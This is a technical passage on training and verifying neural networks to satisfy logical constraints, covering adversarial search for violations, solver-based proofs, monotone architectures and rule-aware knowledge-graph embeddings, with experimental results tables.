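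Negation also changes how DL2 combines conditions. A model breaks transitivity if both body atoms score at least 0.5 and the head scores below 0.5. If the body atoms score 0.3 and 0.4 and the head scores 0.6, the adversary's loss is the sum of the three shortfalls:

0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4

Each unmet condition contributes a full-strength gradient, unlike in the model's own loss, where DL2 multiplies the terms.

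The adversary must also keep z inside an allowed region. Suppose a classifier should give the correct class a raw score above 0 whenever no pixel changes by more than 0.1. A violation is an image that stays within 0.1 of the original and scores at most 0. DL2 could turn both conditions into one loss:

max(0, largest pixel change − 0.1) + max(0, score)

But the two terms differ in size. If the score starts at 12, changing a pixel by 0.5 too much adds only 0.5 to the loss but may lower the score by several points. Gradient steps therefore mostly reduce the score, so the search can end on an image outside the region, which does not violate the rule.

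Fischer and colleagues therefore remove the region constraint from the loss and enforce it by projection. After each step, the search moves every pixel that has changed by more than 0.1 back to the limit. Every candidate then lies in the region, and the gradient depends only on the score. This works for boxes, balls and line segments, which have fast projections, but there is no formula for projecting onto a region like "all photographs of dogs".

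Networks appear much less consistent when the search is used. After ordinary training on CIFAR-10, they satisfied the earlier rule about cars, trucks and dogs on 93.7% of test images, but on only 50.5% when the rule also had to hold for all valid images close to each one.

Fischer and colleagues also built a query language for finding inputs with given properties, and gave each query two minutes. Most queries succeeded, but for the others they could not tell whether a solution existed. *CGDTest* (Nagisetty, Graves and colleagues, 2023) adds noise to a similar search to help it escape local minima. It works on networks with up to 138 million parameters, but returns "incomplete" when time runs out, because the search does not cover the whole space.

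### Regions with physical meaning

Fischer and colleagues mostly searched small regions around training images in their experiments. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) extended the search to hyper-rectangles, which set separate lower and upper limits for each input. This suits controllers, whose inputs have physical units. For example, a rule for an aircraft collision-avoidance system applies when another aircraft is at least 55,948 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while one's own aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. These limits define a hyper-rectangle that need not contain any training example.

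The adversary searches the hyper-rectangle by projected gradient, using a loss from DL2 or a fuzzy logic. Training automatically adjusts the balance between this loss and the data loss.

Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues measured how often a network satisfied a rule, both on random points from the region and on the worst points the adversary could find. On handwritten digits, they required the network's outputs to change by at most 0.05 when each pixel changed by up to 0.3. After ordinary training, the network satisfied this rule on 85.6% of random points but only 0.5% of those the adversary found. Training with DL2 raised these figures to 98.1% and 92.4%.

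They also trained a small network to steer a gliding drone along a straight path. The network has six inputs, including speed and pitch angle, and moves the drone's centre of mass.

| Rule | Ordinary training, random points | Ordinary training, searched points | DL2 training, searched points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the path: pitch down | 96.9% | 34.4% | 98.4% |
| Near the path at a suitable angle: steer moderately | 23.4% | 0% | 95.3% |
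| Just above the path, moving fast and pitching down quickly: pitch up | 0% | 0% | 95.3% |
| Near the path: respond similarly to similar inputs | 57.8% | 0% | 71.9% |

After DL2 training, all four rules held on 100% of random points, so random testing would have missed the remaining failures. Training with fuzzy logic did better than DL2 on the last rule, which held on 93.8% of searched points. The constraints also made the network's predictions less accurate. Every percentage for the drone is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests that each figure comes from only 64 test cases.

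A hyper-rectangle sets fixed limits on each input, so it cannot express every useful region. For example, whether the drone is above a sloping path depends on its height and horizontal position together. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues therefore defined the rules separately around each data point.

The percentages they obtained by search are also upper limits on how often the rule holds throughout the region. The verifier's results in the earlier comparison with Quantitative Linear Logic show that such limits can be very loose.

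### Proving that no violation exists

A solver can cover infinitely many inputs because many networks are piecewise linear. Their units compute ReLU(y) = max(0, y), so once we fix which units have positive inputs, the whole network is a linear function.

Take a network with one input between 0 and 5:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5 × ReLU(x − 3)

Suppose the rule is that f must never fall as x rises. Up to x = 3, the second unit is off and f(x) = x. Above 3, it is on and f(x) = 0.5x + 1.5. Both pieces rise and meet at 3, so no violation exists between 0 and 5. If the weight is −1.5 instead of −0.5, the second piece falls, and the solver can return the pair x = 3 and x = 5, where f drops from 3 to 2.

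Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, use this approach for rules such as "a higher salary never lowers the approved loan, all else equal". They encode the network as linear constraints and add the condition that two inputs violate the rule. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which combines logical case analysis with arithmetic, then finds such a pair or proves that none exists. An extension of the solver can find the largest violation, which gradient search cannot guarantee.

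Searching over all pairs of inputs for the largest violation is slow. It took 48 minutes for one feature in a dataset on car fuel consumption. Fixing one of the two inputs reduced the time to a few seconds, so Sivaraman and colleagues search separately for each training point.

In the network with the weight of −1.5, the training point x = 4 has a score f(x) of 2.5. The input that violates the rule most is 3 among smaller inputs, with a score of 3, and 5 among larger ones, with a score of 2. The inputs 3 and 5 have no labels, so for numerical predictions the method gives all three points the average score, 2.5, and retrains the network on them. For classification, it gives both inputs the training point's label.

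Retraining reduced the number of test points with violations by 62% on average but usually did not remove them all. It also lowered the prediction error on both datasets with numerical targets. On Boston house prices, the mean squared error fell from 14.37 to 11.66 when the rule was that prices fall as crime rises.

To guarantee monotonicity, Sivaraman and colleagues correct the network's outputs at prediction time. For each input, the solver finds the highest score among that input and all inputs that are smaller in the monotonic features and otherwise the same. The system returns this score instead of the network's own. For x = 5 in the example, it returns 3 instead of 2. The corrected score can't fall when a monotonic feature increases, because the solver's search for the larger input still includes every input it considered for the smaller one. The correction barely changed accuracy,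 but it requires a solver call for every prediction, and the uncorrected network still violates monotonicity.

### Solvers inside the training loop

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, continued the loop until the solver found no more violations. They wanted to learn a controller that brings a system, such as an inverted pendulum, to rest at a target state. A Lyapunov function can prove that the controller does this. The function works like a measure of energy. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it always decreases as the system moves.

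They train a neural network to be the Lyapunov function, together with the controller:

1. The learner changes both to reduce violations of these conditions on a sample of states.
2. The falsifier, an SMT solver called dReal, looks for a state that violates them anywhere in the region.
3. If it finds one, the state joins the sample and training continues. If it proves that there is none, the procedure ends.

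The learner's loss uses the same hinges as the inconsistency loss, and new violations need no labels. dReal can handle curved functions because it allows a small numerical error in one direction only. Its proofs that no violation exists are sound, but a state it reports as a violation may only come close to breaking the conditions. Adding such a state to the training sample does no harm.

The method found controllers and proofs for all four systems in the main experiments. The proofs do not cover a small ball around the target, where rounding errors could dominate. For the two hardest systems, Chang and colleagues also relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal. Solver time was 0.6 for the pendulum, which has two state variables, and 458 for a two-link robot with four.

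Returning violations to the learner one at a time can also slow training. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the learner may overfit each new point, and the solver then finds another violation nearby. Its remedy is to add extra points with each violation, even if some of them do not break the rule.

Other researchers have replaced the solver during training with projected gradient search, which *PolarNet* (2026) describes as more efficient, but this search cannot supply the final proof. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) keeps the proof but replaces dReal with α,β-CROWN, a verifier designed for neural networks. Formal verification was still hard to scale, and the paper also offers weaker, more empirical checks for larger systems.

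Training with a solver in the loop does not always end with a proof. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) trains a different kind of stability certificate, and 11 of its 20 runs on a three-dimensional system ended with a proof. The other nine were inconclusive.

### What limits the size of the network

Each ReLU unit can be on or off, so a network with 100 units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Rules that compare several answers increase this number because the solver must consider all the outputs together. Symmetry needs two copies of the network, and transitivity needs three.

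Solvers rule out many cases without checking them one by one, but no known method is fast for every network. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that checking monotonicity is as hard as certifying that small input changes cannot alter a classifier's answer. Both problems are co-NP-complete, and most computer scientists expect that no efficient general algorithm exists for such problems. Checking networks with sigmoid units, which are curved, is at least as hard.

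α,β-CROWN avoids many of the cases by calculating bounds. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain the method, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a rule's head scores x + 0.1 and its body scores ReLU(2x − 1), for x between 0 and 1. The verifier must show that the head always scores more than the body.

The simplest approach bounds each score separately. The head is at least 0.1 and the body is at most 1, so the difference is at least −0.9. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the constraint holds, so the verifier splits the region in half. For x up to 0.5, the body is 0 and the difference is at least 0.1, so the constraint holds there. The other half needs three more splits. This repeated splitting is called branch and bound.

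α,β-CROWN uses straight lines as bounds instead of single numbers. Between 0 and 1, ReLU(2x − 1) never exceeds x. The difference is therefore at least (x + 0.1) − x = 0.1 everywhere, and the proof needs no splits. Better bounds leave fewer regions to split, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of regions at once. The verifier returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". An "unknown" means that the bounds were still too loose when it stopped, so it is evidence neither for nor against the rule.

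Splitting takes much more computation as the number of inputs grows. Halving the range of each of the drone's six inputs gives 64 regions. A transitivity rule over three embeddings of 100 numbers each has 300 inputs, and halving each range once would give about 10⁹⁰ regions. A verifier can split more selectively, but it needs tight bounds to avoid most of the splits.

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still describe neural network verification as an open problem. α,β-CROWN won the competition, in which a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout earned none and a wrong answer lost 150. The organisers also had to deal with rounding, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic while networks run with limited precision. A violation very close to the boundary can therefore appear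 or disappear depending on the software.

The competition's standard format could not express rules that apply the same network several times, such as symmetry and transitivity, until a new version was released in 2026. The new version does not make these rules easier to prove.

### Networks that cannot break the rule

Some rules can be built into a network, which makes the search unnecessary. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) uses networks that replace every weight with its absolute value. If the units' outputs also never fall as their inputs rise, raising an input to the network can never lower the network's output.

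Monotonicity can also make other rules easier to prove. A function that never decreases as its inputs increase reaches its maximum over a box at the top corner, so checking that one point can cover the whole box. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) trains monotone networks as safety certificates and stops only when the violation loss is exactly zero. The paper proves that zero loss guarantees safety for these networks, although zero loss on sampled points does not guarantee it in general.

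Making a network monotonic by construction can prevent it from fitting the data. Sivaraman and colleagues compared two such designs with their own method, which combines retraining with correction by the solver. On Boston house prices, with the rule that more rooms never lower the price, the two designs had mean squared errors of 30.88 and 15.93, compared with 11.54 for their method. On the classification datasets, the better of the two designs did about as well as their method.

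## What obeying a rule costs in fitting specific facts

A model uses the same parameters to fit facts about single pairs of entities and to obey a rule that covers every entity. Sometimes no setting of the parameters does both, so the trained model gets some of the facts wrong or breaks the rule in some cases.

### Which parameters learn the rule

In Minervini and colleagues' method, the penalty changes only relation vectors, so the model learns about particular entities only from the data loss.

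Rocktäschel, Singh and Riedel (2015), in *Injecting Logical Background Knowledge into Embeddings for Relation Extraction*, described an earlier method that applied rules to real entities. It used the same kind of model as lifted rule injection, with one vector for each pair of entities, and converted the model's scores into probabilities. For each rule, it used every pair for which the data contained at least one of the rule's atoms, and an equal number of random pairs for which the data contained none. If the body has probability a and the head b, the loss on a pair is −log(1 − a(1 − b)). A gradient step on this loss changes the two relation vectors and moves the pair's own vector towards the head's vector and away from the body's.

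Suppose the rule is that a professor at a university is also an employee there, and the vector for the pair (Ann, Oxford) is (1, −0.5). One gradient step of size 1 on the pair's vector moves it to (0.57, 0.47):

| Relation and its vector | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| professor-at (2, 0) | 2.00 | 1.14 |
| employee-at (0, 2) | −1.00 | 0.95 |
| studied-at (1, −1) | 1.50 | 0.10 |

The probability that Ann studied at Oxford falls from 82% to 52%, even though the rule has nothing to do with studying. If the training data contain that fact, the data loss will raise the probability again. Otherwise, the model may lose a correct prediction.

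Changing a relation vector leaves studied-at alone but has a different side effect, which is to shift the scores for every other professor and employee in the graph. Rocktäschel and colleagues' method has both side effects, as does KALE, a 2016 method that also applies rules to sampled entities and changes their embeddings.

Demeester and colleagues tested lifted rule injection, which changes only relation vectors, with the same rules as Rocktäschel and colleagues' older method. With all training facts for the Freebase relations removed, lifted rule injection scored 0.35 on a precision measure that runs from 0 to 1, and the older method scored 0.38. Lifted rule injection did better once more than 7.5% of the facts were available. Demeester and colleagues credit this to their data loss, which compares true facts with unobserved ones, so the result does not show that changing only relation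 vectors is better.

The same experiment shows why rules cannot replace facts. When a relation had no facts, only the penalty changed its vector, and an implication can only raise the weights of its head relation. Demeester and colleagues therefore started those weights at about −8 to keep the scores from ending up too high.

### The weight as an exchange rate

The weight λ determines how much fit to the data is traded for consistency. At the minimum of data loss + λ × inconsistency loss, reducing the inconsistency loss slightly further would raise the data loss by λ times that reduction. If the data loss rose by less, training could still lower the total.

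An experiment by Chevallier and Whyte (2022), in *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving*, shows that obeying a rule can worsen a network's fit to specific facts. They trained a network to imitate a demonstrated path across a plane while obeying a rule that the path stay out of a disc, touch a certain point and keep below a certain height. The rule applied directly to the path the network produced, so there was no adversary.

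| Weight on the rule | Imitation loss | Rule loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.005 | 0.161 |
| 1 | 0.0318 | 0.0291 |
| 4 | 0.0358 | 0.0269 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 1 increased the imitation loss by about 0.2 for each unit decrease in the rule loss. Raising it from 1 to 4 increased the imitation loss by about 1.8 per unit. Both ratios fall between the old weight and the new one, as expected from the argument above, although the second is based on very small differences. With a weight of 1, the path still cut briefly through the disc and stopped short of the point. With a weight of 4, it avoided the disc and came closer to the point.

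### How strong the conflict can be

Enforcing transitivity in DistMult can prevent a relation vector from storing any facts, because only a vector of zeros obeys the rule everywhere on the unit cube. Such a vector gives every pair a score of 0.

Minervini and colleagues do not calculate how large the conflict is, but a minimum follows from their definitions. Let P be the sum of a relation's positive weights and N the sum of its negative weights without their minus signs. The adversary can choose:

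- h₁ = h₃ = 0.5 and h₂ = 1 wherever the weight is positive
- h₁ = h₃ = 1 and h₂ = 0 wherever the weight is negative

Both body atoms then score P/2 and the head scores P/4 − N, so the Gödel loss is P/4 + N.

The data loss is zero only if true triples score at least 1 and false triples score at most −1. Vectors on the cube contain no negative numbers, so no pair can score above P or below −N. If a relation fits even one true and one false triple perfectly, P and N must therefore both be at least 1, and the worst-case inconsistency loss is at least 1.25.

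We can compare this with the cost of erasing the relation. If its vector is all zeros, the inconsistency loss is zero and the data loss is 1 for each labelled triple. Erasing the relation is therefore cheaper than fitting all its triples whenever it has fewer than 1.25 × λ of them. At λ = 1, two triples are enough to make fitting them potentially worthwhile. At λ = 10,000, the highest weight Minervini and colleagues tried, it takes at least 12,500. The average relation in their Freebase graph had about 750 training facts, plus the false triples generated from them. (A vector that fits only some of the triples may have a lower total loss than either extreme.)

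The conflict remains when a rule involves three different relations, such as the rule that people speak the official language of their country. DistMult can obey this rule everywhere on the cube only if "speaks" never gets a negative score and at least one of "nationality" and "official language" never gets a positive one. The rule then holds vacuously, because the model never accepts both of its conditions.

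A simple implication does not have this problem. Suppose capital has the weights (1, −2) and contains has (2, −1). Each weight for capital is below the matching weight for contains, so the rule that a country contains its capital holds on the whole cube. With France = (1, 1), Paris = (1, 0), Lyon = (1, 1) and Tokyo = (0, 1), the model also gets every fact right:

| Pair | Score for capital | Score for contains |
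|---|---|---|
| France, Paris | 1 | 2 |
| France, Lyon | −1 | 1 |
| France, Tokyo | −2 | −1 |

All true triples score at least 1 and all false ones at most −1, so both losses are zero. How much obeying a rule worsens the model's fit to specific facts therefore depends on whether its scoring formula can express the rule.

### When the label is wrong

Rules and data can also conflict because training labels some true triples false when they are missing from the graph. Suppose the graph records that Paris is the capital of France but omits that France contains Paris. Any model that obeys the rule that a country contains its capital for this pair has a data loss of at least 2 on the two triples. The label on the missing triple is wrong, so the more accurate model has the higher data loss.

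Mashkova and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion*, tried to improve the false examples used in training. They worked with ontologies, which define concepts and the logical relations between them. A new statement may follow from the ontology, contradict it, or do neither. Ordinary training treats all unrecorded statements as false, so it gives a plausible new statement the same label as one that contradicts the ontology.

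In tests of seven models on part of a pizza ontology and a slice of the Gene Ontology with around a thousand classes, replacing random false statements with real contradictions made the models' scores more faithful to the logic but worsened their ranking of known facts. Some of that decline may come from the test itself, because standard ranking tests count unrecorded statements as false.

Mashkova and Hoehndorf define four levels of faithfulness. The lowest requires every statement that follows from the ontology to score higher than every contradiction. The highest also requires the model to rank undecided statements by the share of possible worlds consistent with the ontology in which each is true. None of the seven models was faithful across all four levels, and good ranking accuracy did not imply faithfulness.

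### Why training stops short of the extreme

Minervini and colleagues' models still fit specific facts when trained to obey transitivity. On Freebase, the share of correct answers ranked in the top ten fell by less than half a percentage point for facts that no rule implied. They chose the weight λ by trying several values, and a value that erased facts would have scored badly.

The search also rarely applies the full penalty, because it takes few steps and sometimes fails to start. A weak search therefore acts like a smaller λ, except that its effect varies from round to round.

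Restricting the search to vectors near real entities would reduce the conflict more deliberately. For example, a DistMult relation might have a weight of 1 in a single position, where every entity has either 0 or 1. The relation holds when both entities have a 1, so it is transitive. If the adversary may move each number by up to 0.1 while staying on the cube, the worst violation is 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, compared with 0.25 on the whole cube. The restriction therefore reduces the penalty for the same relation vector to about a third.

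With two positions, an entity with the vector (1, 1) can link (1, 0) to (0, 1), which have no 1 in the same position. If the graph contains entities with these three vectors, the violation is real and the model should be penalized for it. If it contains none, a search near real entities will miss the violation, while a search of the whole cube will still train the model to remove it.

The restriction weakens the guarantee, since a new entity may fall in a region the adversary never searched. It also brings back part of the combinatorial problem, because the search must also select which entities to combine.

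### The cost measured on image classifiers

DL2, the 2019 system by Fischer and colleagues, restricts the search in this way. It looks for violations near training images, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 in the experiments on robustness and smoothness. Four of the rules were:

- Robustness: every image near a training image must give the correct label a probability above a threshold, apparently a little over one half.
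- Lipschitz: the raw scores of two images may differ by at most L times the distance between the images.
- Similar classes: the earlier rule about cars, trucks and dogs, plus similar rules for other groups of classes.
- Segment: an image partway between two others must receive predictions partway between theirs.

The table gives each figure before and after adding the rule:

| Rule and dataset | Rule satisfied | Accuracy | Seconds per pass through the data |
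|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, Fashion-MNIST | 0% → 99.91% | 92.56% → 92.93% | 14 → 533 |
| Lipschitz, Fashion-MNIST | 0% → 98.64% | 92.79% → 81.10% | 8 → 401 |
| Lipschitz, CIFAR-10 | 0% → 99.55% | 92.11% → 92.05% | 40 → 288 |
| Similar classes, CIFAR-10 | 50.47% → 99.42% | 91.89% → 88.99% | 40 → 424 |
| Segment, Fashion-MNIST | 21.24% → 53.16% | 88.58% → 87.77% | 14 → 31 |

Enforcing the Lipschitz rule lowered accuracy by nearly 12 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The rule does not refer to labels, and a network that gives every image the same scores satisfies it perfectly. The data loss, however, rewards large differences between scores.

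The limit on Fashion-MNIST was L = 0.3, so the raw scores of two images at a distance of 5 could differ by at most 1.5. If one shows a shirt and the other a coat, the network can still label both correctly. But if it is equally confident in both and assigns probability only to those two labels, that confidence can't exceed about 74%. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell by only 0.06 points under a stricter limit of 0.1, probably because digits are easier to tell apart.

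Fischer and colleagues trained for 200 passes through the data and reported the network from the last 25 passes with the highest product of accuracy and rule satisfaction. For the Lipschitz rule on Fashion-MNIST, that product is 0.80, so no other network from those 25 passes can have kept the original accuracy of 92.79% while satisfying the rule in more than about 86% of cases. They used one weight for each rule and dataset, so we do not know whether a smaller weight would have given a better compromise.

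The reported figures are poor evidence that a network can obey the robustness rule without losing accuracy. The network is said to satisfy the rule for 99.91% of images, but its accuracy is only 92.93%. Every image belongs to its own neighbourhood, so a network that satisfies the rule near an image must also label that image correctly. Both figures can therefore be right only if they refer to different images or the test was weaker than the rule as written. The rule still seems compatible with accuracy, because it includes the correct label and so pushes the network in the same direction as the data loss.

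When Fischer and colleagues applied the rule about similar classes only to the training images, satisfaction of the rule rose from 93.67% to 99.68% and accuracy rose from 91.69% to 91.91%. When they also searched near those images for violations, accuracy fell by 2.9 points. The version with search also required a larger gap between the scores, so the search may not explain the whole difference.

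Searching also slowed training. Fischer and colleagues report that it took roughly ten times as long as ordinary training, but their measurements range from 2 to 61 times. The slowest case, robustness on handwritten digits, used 50 search steps for each update. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 5 to 10 steps and took 7 to 11 times as long as ordinary training. Rules that applied only to training images roughly doubled the time.

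### Rules with exceptions

A hard rule holds without exception, and an expert usually has to write or check it. A soft rule may have exceptions, and a program can extract it from the graph along with a confidence level. *Generating Graph-Like Logical Rules for Knowledge Graph Reasoning via Diffusion Models* defines confidence as the share of cases satisfying a rule's body that also satisfy its head, a standard measure that the 2026 paper uses to judge rules. If a graph gives the nationality of 100 people and shows that 90 of them speak their country's official language, the rule that people speak their country's official language has a confidence of 0.9.

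Searching for the worst case works poorly for soft rules because the exceptions are the worst cases. Suppose the model has correctly learned that one person does not speak the official language. The rule's body scores at least 1 and its head at most −1, so the violation is at least 2. The worst-case loss is therefore at least 2 whether one person in 10 is an exception or one in 10,000. If every exception has a violation of 2, a penalty averaged over real people would be 0.2 in the first case and 0.0002 in the second.

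Multiplying the penalty by the rule's confidence, as Ding and colleagues do, barely helps. A confidence of 0.9 lowers the penalty only from 2 to 1.8, so training still pushes the model to forget the exception. A short search may never find the exception, but a better adversary would be more likely to find it, which would make the problem worse.

In *Knowledge Graph Embedding with Iterative Guidance from Soft Rules* (2017), Guo, Wang and colleagues criticised earlier methods for relying on hard rules and applying them only once. They proposed using soft rules to guide the embeddings repeatedly during training. *SLogic* (2025) replaces a rule's fixed confidence with a learned score that depends on the question. Unlike a single λ, this score can give the same rule a large weight for one person and a small weight for another.

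*SLogic* also addresses rules with little evidence. A rule that held in 3 out of 3 cases has a confidence of 1, but the sample is tiny. *SLogic* therefore also computes the Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate of the true rate. At the usual 95% level, the bound is 0.44 for 3 out of 3 cases and 0.86 for 270 out of 300.

### Rules built into the model

In DistMult, transitivity conflicts with the facts because multiplication cannot express it. A model that compares numbers can obey transitivity without giving up every fact. *Differentiable Reasoning about Knowledge Graphs with Region-based Graph Neural Networks* (Pavlović, Sallinger and Schockaert, 2024) proposes such a model, RESHUFFLE. In the simplest case, a relation holds between two entities if every number in the first entity's vector is at most the matching number in the second's. If cat ≤ feline and feline ≤ animal in every position,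 then cat ≤ animal in every position, whatever the vectors are.

RESHUFFLE starts with random entity vectors and updates them from the facts. For each fact, it raises the numbers in the second vector wherever the first vector's are higher. Suppose cat starts as (1, 0, 0), feline as (0, 1, 0) and animal as (0, 0, 1):

| | cat | feline | animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
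| Round 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |
| Round 2 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |

The model now accepts that a cat is an animal without being given that fact, and it still rejects "an animal is a cat". As in the 2017 method, the relation parameters hold the rules and the entity vectors hold the facts. For other relations, RESHUFFLE can compare different positions, so it can represent rules that combine several relations. Pavlović and colleagues prove that it can capture any set of such chain rules without adding unwanted ones, as long as the number of reasoning steps is limited.

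A trained RESHUFFLE model may still break some rules. It learns from the graph which positions to compare, but only as approximate weights. Its graded scores can also break transitivity. If three entities have the numbers 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 in one position, each of the two body atoms misses by 0.1 and the head misses by 0.2. The model then accepts the body and rejects the head if its cutoff tolerates a miss of 0.15.

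Comparing numbers also makes specific facts harder to fit. In the example, animal is now (1, 1, 1), so the model would accept any entity made of zeros and ones as an animal. Longer vectors postpone this problem but do not remove it. Suppose every number starts as 0 or 1 with equal probability, as in RESHUFFLE, and animal has taken on the 1s from the vectors of ten other entities. A given position in its vector is still 0 with probability 1/2,048. An unrelated entity has a 1 there half the time, so each position excludes it with probability 1/4,096. With 100 positions, the model would wrongly accept about 98% of unrelated entities as animals. Pavlović and colleagues note that the vectors must be long enough, and this calculation suggests that large categories need very long ones.

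Other models represent each relation as a geometric region, and a triple counts as true if its two entity vectors together fall inside that region. Researchers have tried boxes, parallelograms, octagons and, in *Knowledge Graph Embeddings with Representing Relations as Annular Sectors* (2025), slices of rings. The shape limits which rules a model can express. BoxE, which uses boxes, cannot represent a rule that chains two relations to imply a third. It still gets strong results on standard benchmarks, as Pavlović and colleagues point out, so a model can rank missing facts well even if it cannot express the rules that connect them.

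## When the penalty improved results and when it did not

Training on rule violations raised accuracy most when the test required facts that follow from the rules and the model had not already learned those rules from its data. On ordinary test sets, it usually made models more consistent but left their accuracy almost unchanged. These experiments date from 2017 to 2019 and used models that are small by today's standards, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the scores.

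### Rules that the training data never show

Minervini and colleagues built small artificial graphs in which a model could find the right answers only by using the rules. Each graph had 30 entities, 15 relations and 135 training facts, drawn at random so that they contained no evidence of the rules. The researchers then made up ten rules of one kind and deduced every new fact that followed from them. They paired each new fact with a false triple, made by changing its subject or object, and tested whether the model ranked the true triples above the false ones.

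They scored the ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of accepted triples that are true, recall is the share of true triples that the model accepts, and the curve plots one against the other as the cutoff for acceptance falls. A perfect ranking scores 100. A random one scores about 50, because half of the test triples are true. The table gives averages over ten runs with embeddings on the unit cube:

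| Rule | DistMult, without → with rules | ComplEx, without → with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | 96.0 → 95.9 | 45.0 → 90.6 |
| Implication | 59.2 → 86.3 | 60.8 → 85.8 |
| Implication with swapped arguments | 59.6 → 76.6 | 54.7 → 87.5 |
| Transitivity of one relation | 45.0 → 65.9 | 40.9 → 54.8 |
| Chain of three different relations | 41.9 → 44.9 | 39.1 → 40.3 |

The penalty worked well for rules with one atom in the body. It did not improve DistMult on symmetry rules because DistMult's formula already ignores the order of subject and object. DistMult without the penalty scored higher on these rules than ComplEx with it.

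The penalty helped very little on chains of three relations. DistMult's score of 44.9 is still below that of a random ranking, and it reached only 49.8 on the unit sphere. One likely cause is the conflict described in the previous section. On the cube, DistMult can satisfy such a rule everywhere only by never accepting both of its conditions, which doesn't help it accept the conclusion. But transitivity of a single relation involves the same kind of conflict, and DistMult gained 21 points there. Minervini and colleagues also used a single search step and a fixed weight of 1 in these experiments, so other settings might have done better on chains.

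### Facts that follow from the rules

FB122, the Freebase graph used in the experiments, has 9,738 entities, 122 relation types and 91,638 training facts. Its test set has 6,186 facts that follow from the training facts and the rules, and 5,057 that do not follow from any rule.

Minervini and colleagues report the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer. A correct answer ranked first counts as 1, second as 0.5 and tenth as 0.1.

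| Test facts | Model | MRR, without → with rules | Correct answer in top ten, without → with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by the rules | DistMult | 0.874 → 0.948 | 94.7% → 99.2% |
| Implied by the rules | ComplEx | 0.887 → 0.984 | 92.4% → 99.4% |
| Not implied | DistMult | 0.313 → 0.330 | 45.3% → 44.9% |
| Not implied | ComplEx | 0.329 → 0.338 | 46.2% → 45.9% |

Nearly all of the improvement was on facts that the rules imply. On the other facts, MRR rose slightly while the share of correct answers in the top ten fell slightly. This can happen because MRR depends mostly on the first few places. Moving an answer from second place to first raises its score by 0.5, while moving one from tenth to eleventh lowers it by less than 0.01.

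The overall gain therefore depends on the share of test facts that the rules imply. ComplEx's MRR over all test facts rose from 0.641 to 0.698, but the rules imply 55% of those facts. If they implied only 10%, the same gains on implied and non-implied facts would raise the overall MRR by about 0.02.

The result also does not show whether the penalty is the best way to use the rules. A program could instead deduce the implied facts without a neural network and add them to the training data. KALE's developers, whose 2016 method applies rules to sampled entities, tested this alternative with TransE, an older link predictor. In TransE, the sum of the subject's embedding and the relation's vector should be close to the object's embedding.

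| Training of TransE on FB122 | MRR, implied facts | MRR, other facts | MRR, all facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | 0.630 | 0.296 | 0.480 |
| Known and deduced facts | 0.713 | 0.291 | 0.523 |
| Known facts and a penalty on sampled entities | 0.684 | 0.325 | 0.523 |

Adding the deduced facts did better on the implied facts, and the penalty did better on the rest. Minervini and colleagues copied these figures for comparison but did not train DistMult or ComplEx on the deduced facts, so we can't tell whether their penalty would have beaten that simpler method.

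### Rules that the model has already learned

On WN18, the graph drawn from WordNet, the penalty left ComplEx's MRR unchanged at 0.942 and raised DistMult's from 0.850 to 0.851. Minervini and colleagues suggest that the models had enough training data to learn the rules without it.

Whether a rule improves results depends on the model as well as the data. The rules imply 72% of WN18's test facts, and ComplEx already had an MRR of 0.996 on these after ordinary training, so it had almost no room to improve. TransE scored only 0.511 on the same facts, and KALE's penalty raised this to 0.787.

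To test their explanation, Minervini and colleagues cut the training data. For relations that appear in the head of a rule, they kept only a share of the facts:

| Share of facts kept | MRR without rules | MRR with rules | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.356 | 0.366 | 0.010 |
| 30% | 0.418 | 0.423 | 0.005 |
| 40% | 0.480 | 0.484 | 0.004 |
| 50% | 0.538 | 0.540 | 0.002 |

The gain shrinks as the data grow, as the explanation predicts, but even with a fifth of the facts it is tiny compared with the drop in MRR from 0.942 to 0.356. If missing evidence for the rules were the only problem, supplying the rules should have recovered much more. The gain may be small partly because of how the data were cut. A relation in the head of one rule can also be in the body of another, and removing its facts then removes premises the other rule needs. For example, the rule that a country contains its capital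 can't help with a country whose capital is missing from the graph.

### Test sets that never ask about the rule

In their 2018 experiments on natural language inference, Minervini and Riedel took networks that had finished ordinary training and trained them for ten more passes through the data, with the adversary searching for sentences that broke their five rules. Violations on SNLI's test set fell sharply. Accuracy hardly moved on SNLI and rose a little more on MultiNLI:

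| Network | SNLI test accuracy, before → after | MultiNLI test accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| cBiLSTM | 80.99% → 81.12% | 63.95% → 66.68% |
| DAM | 86.29% → 86.43% | 73.28% → 73.51% |
| ESIM | 87.25% → 87.55% | 75.22% → 75.80% |

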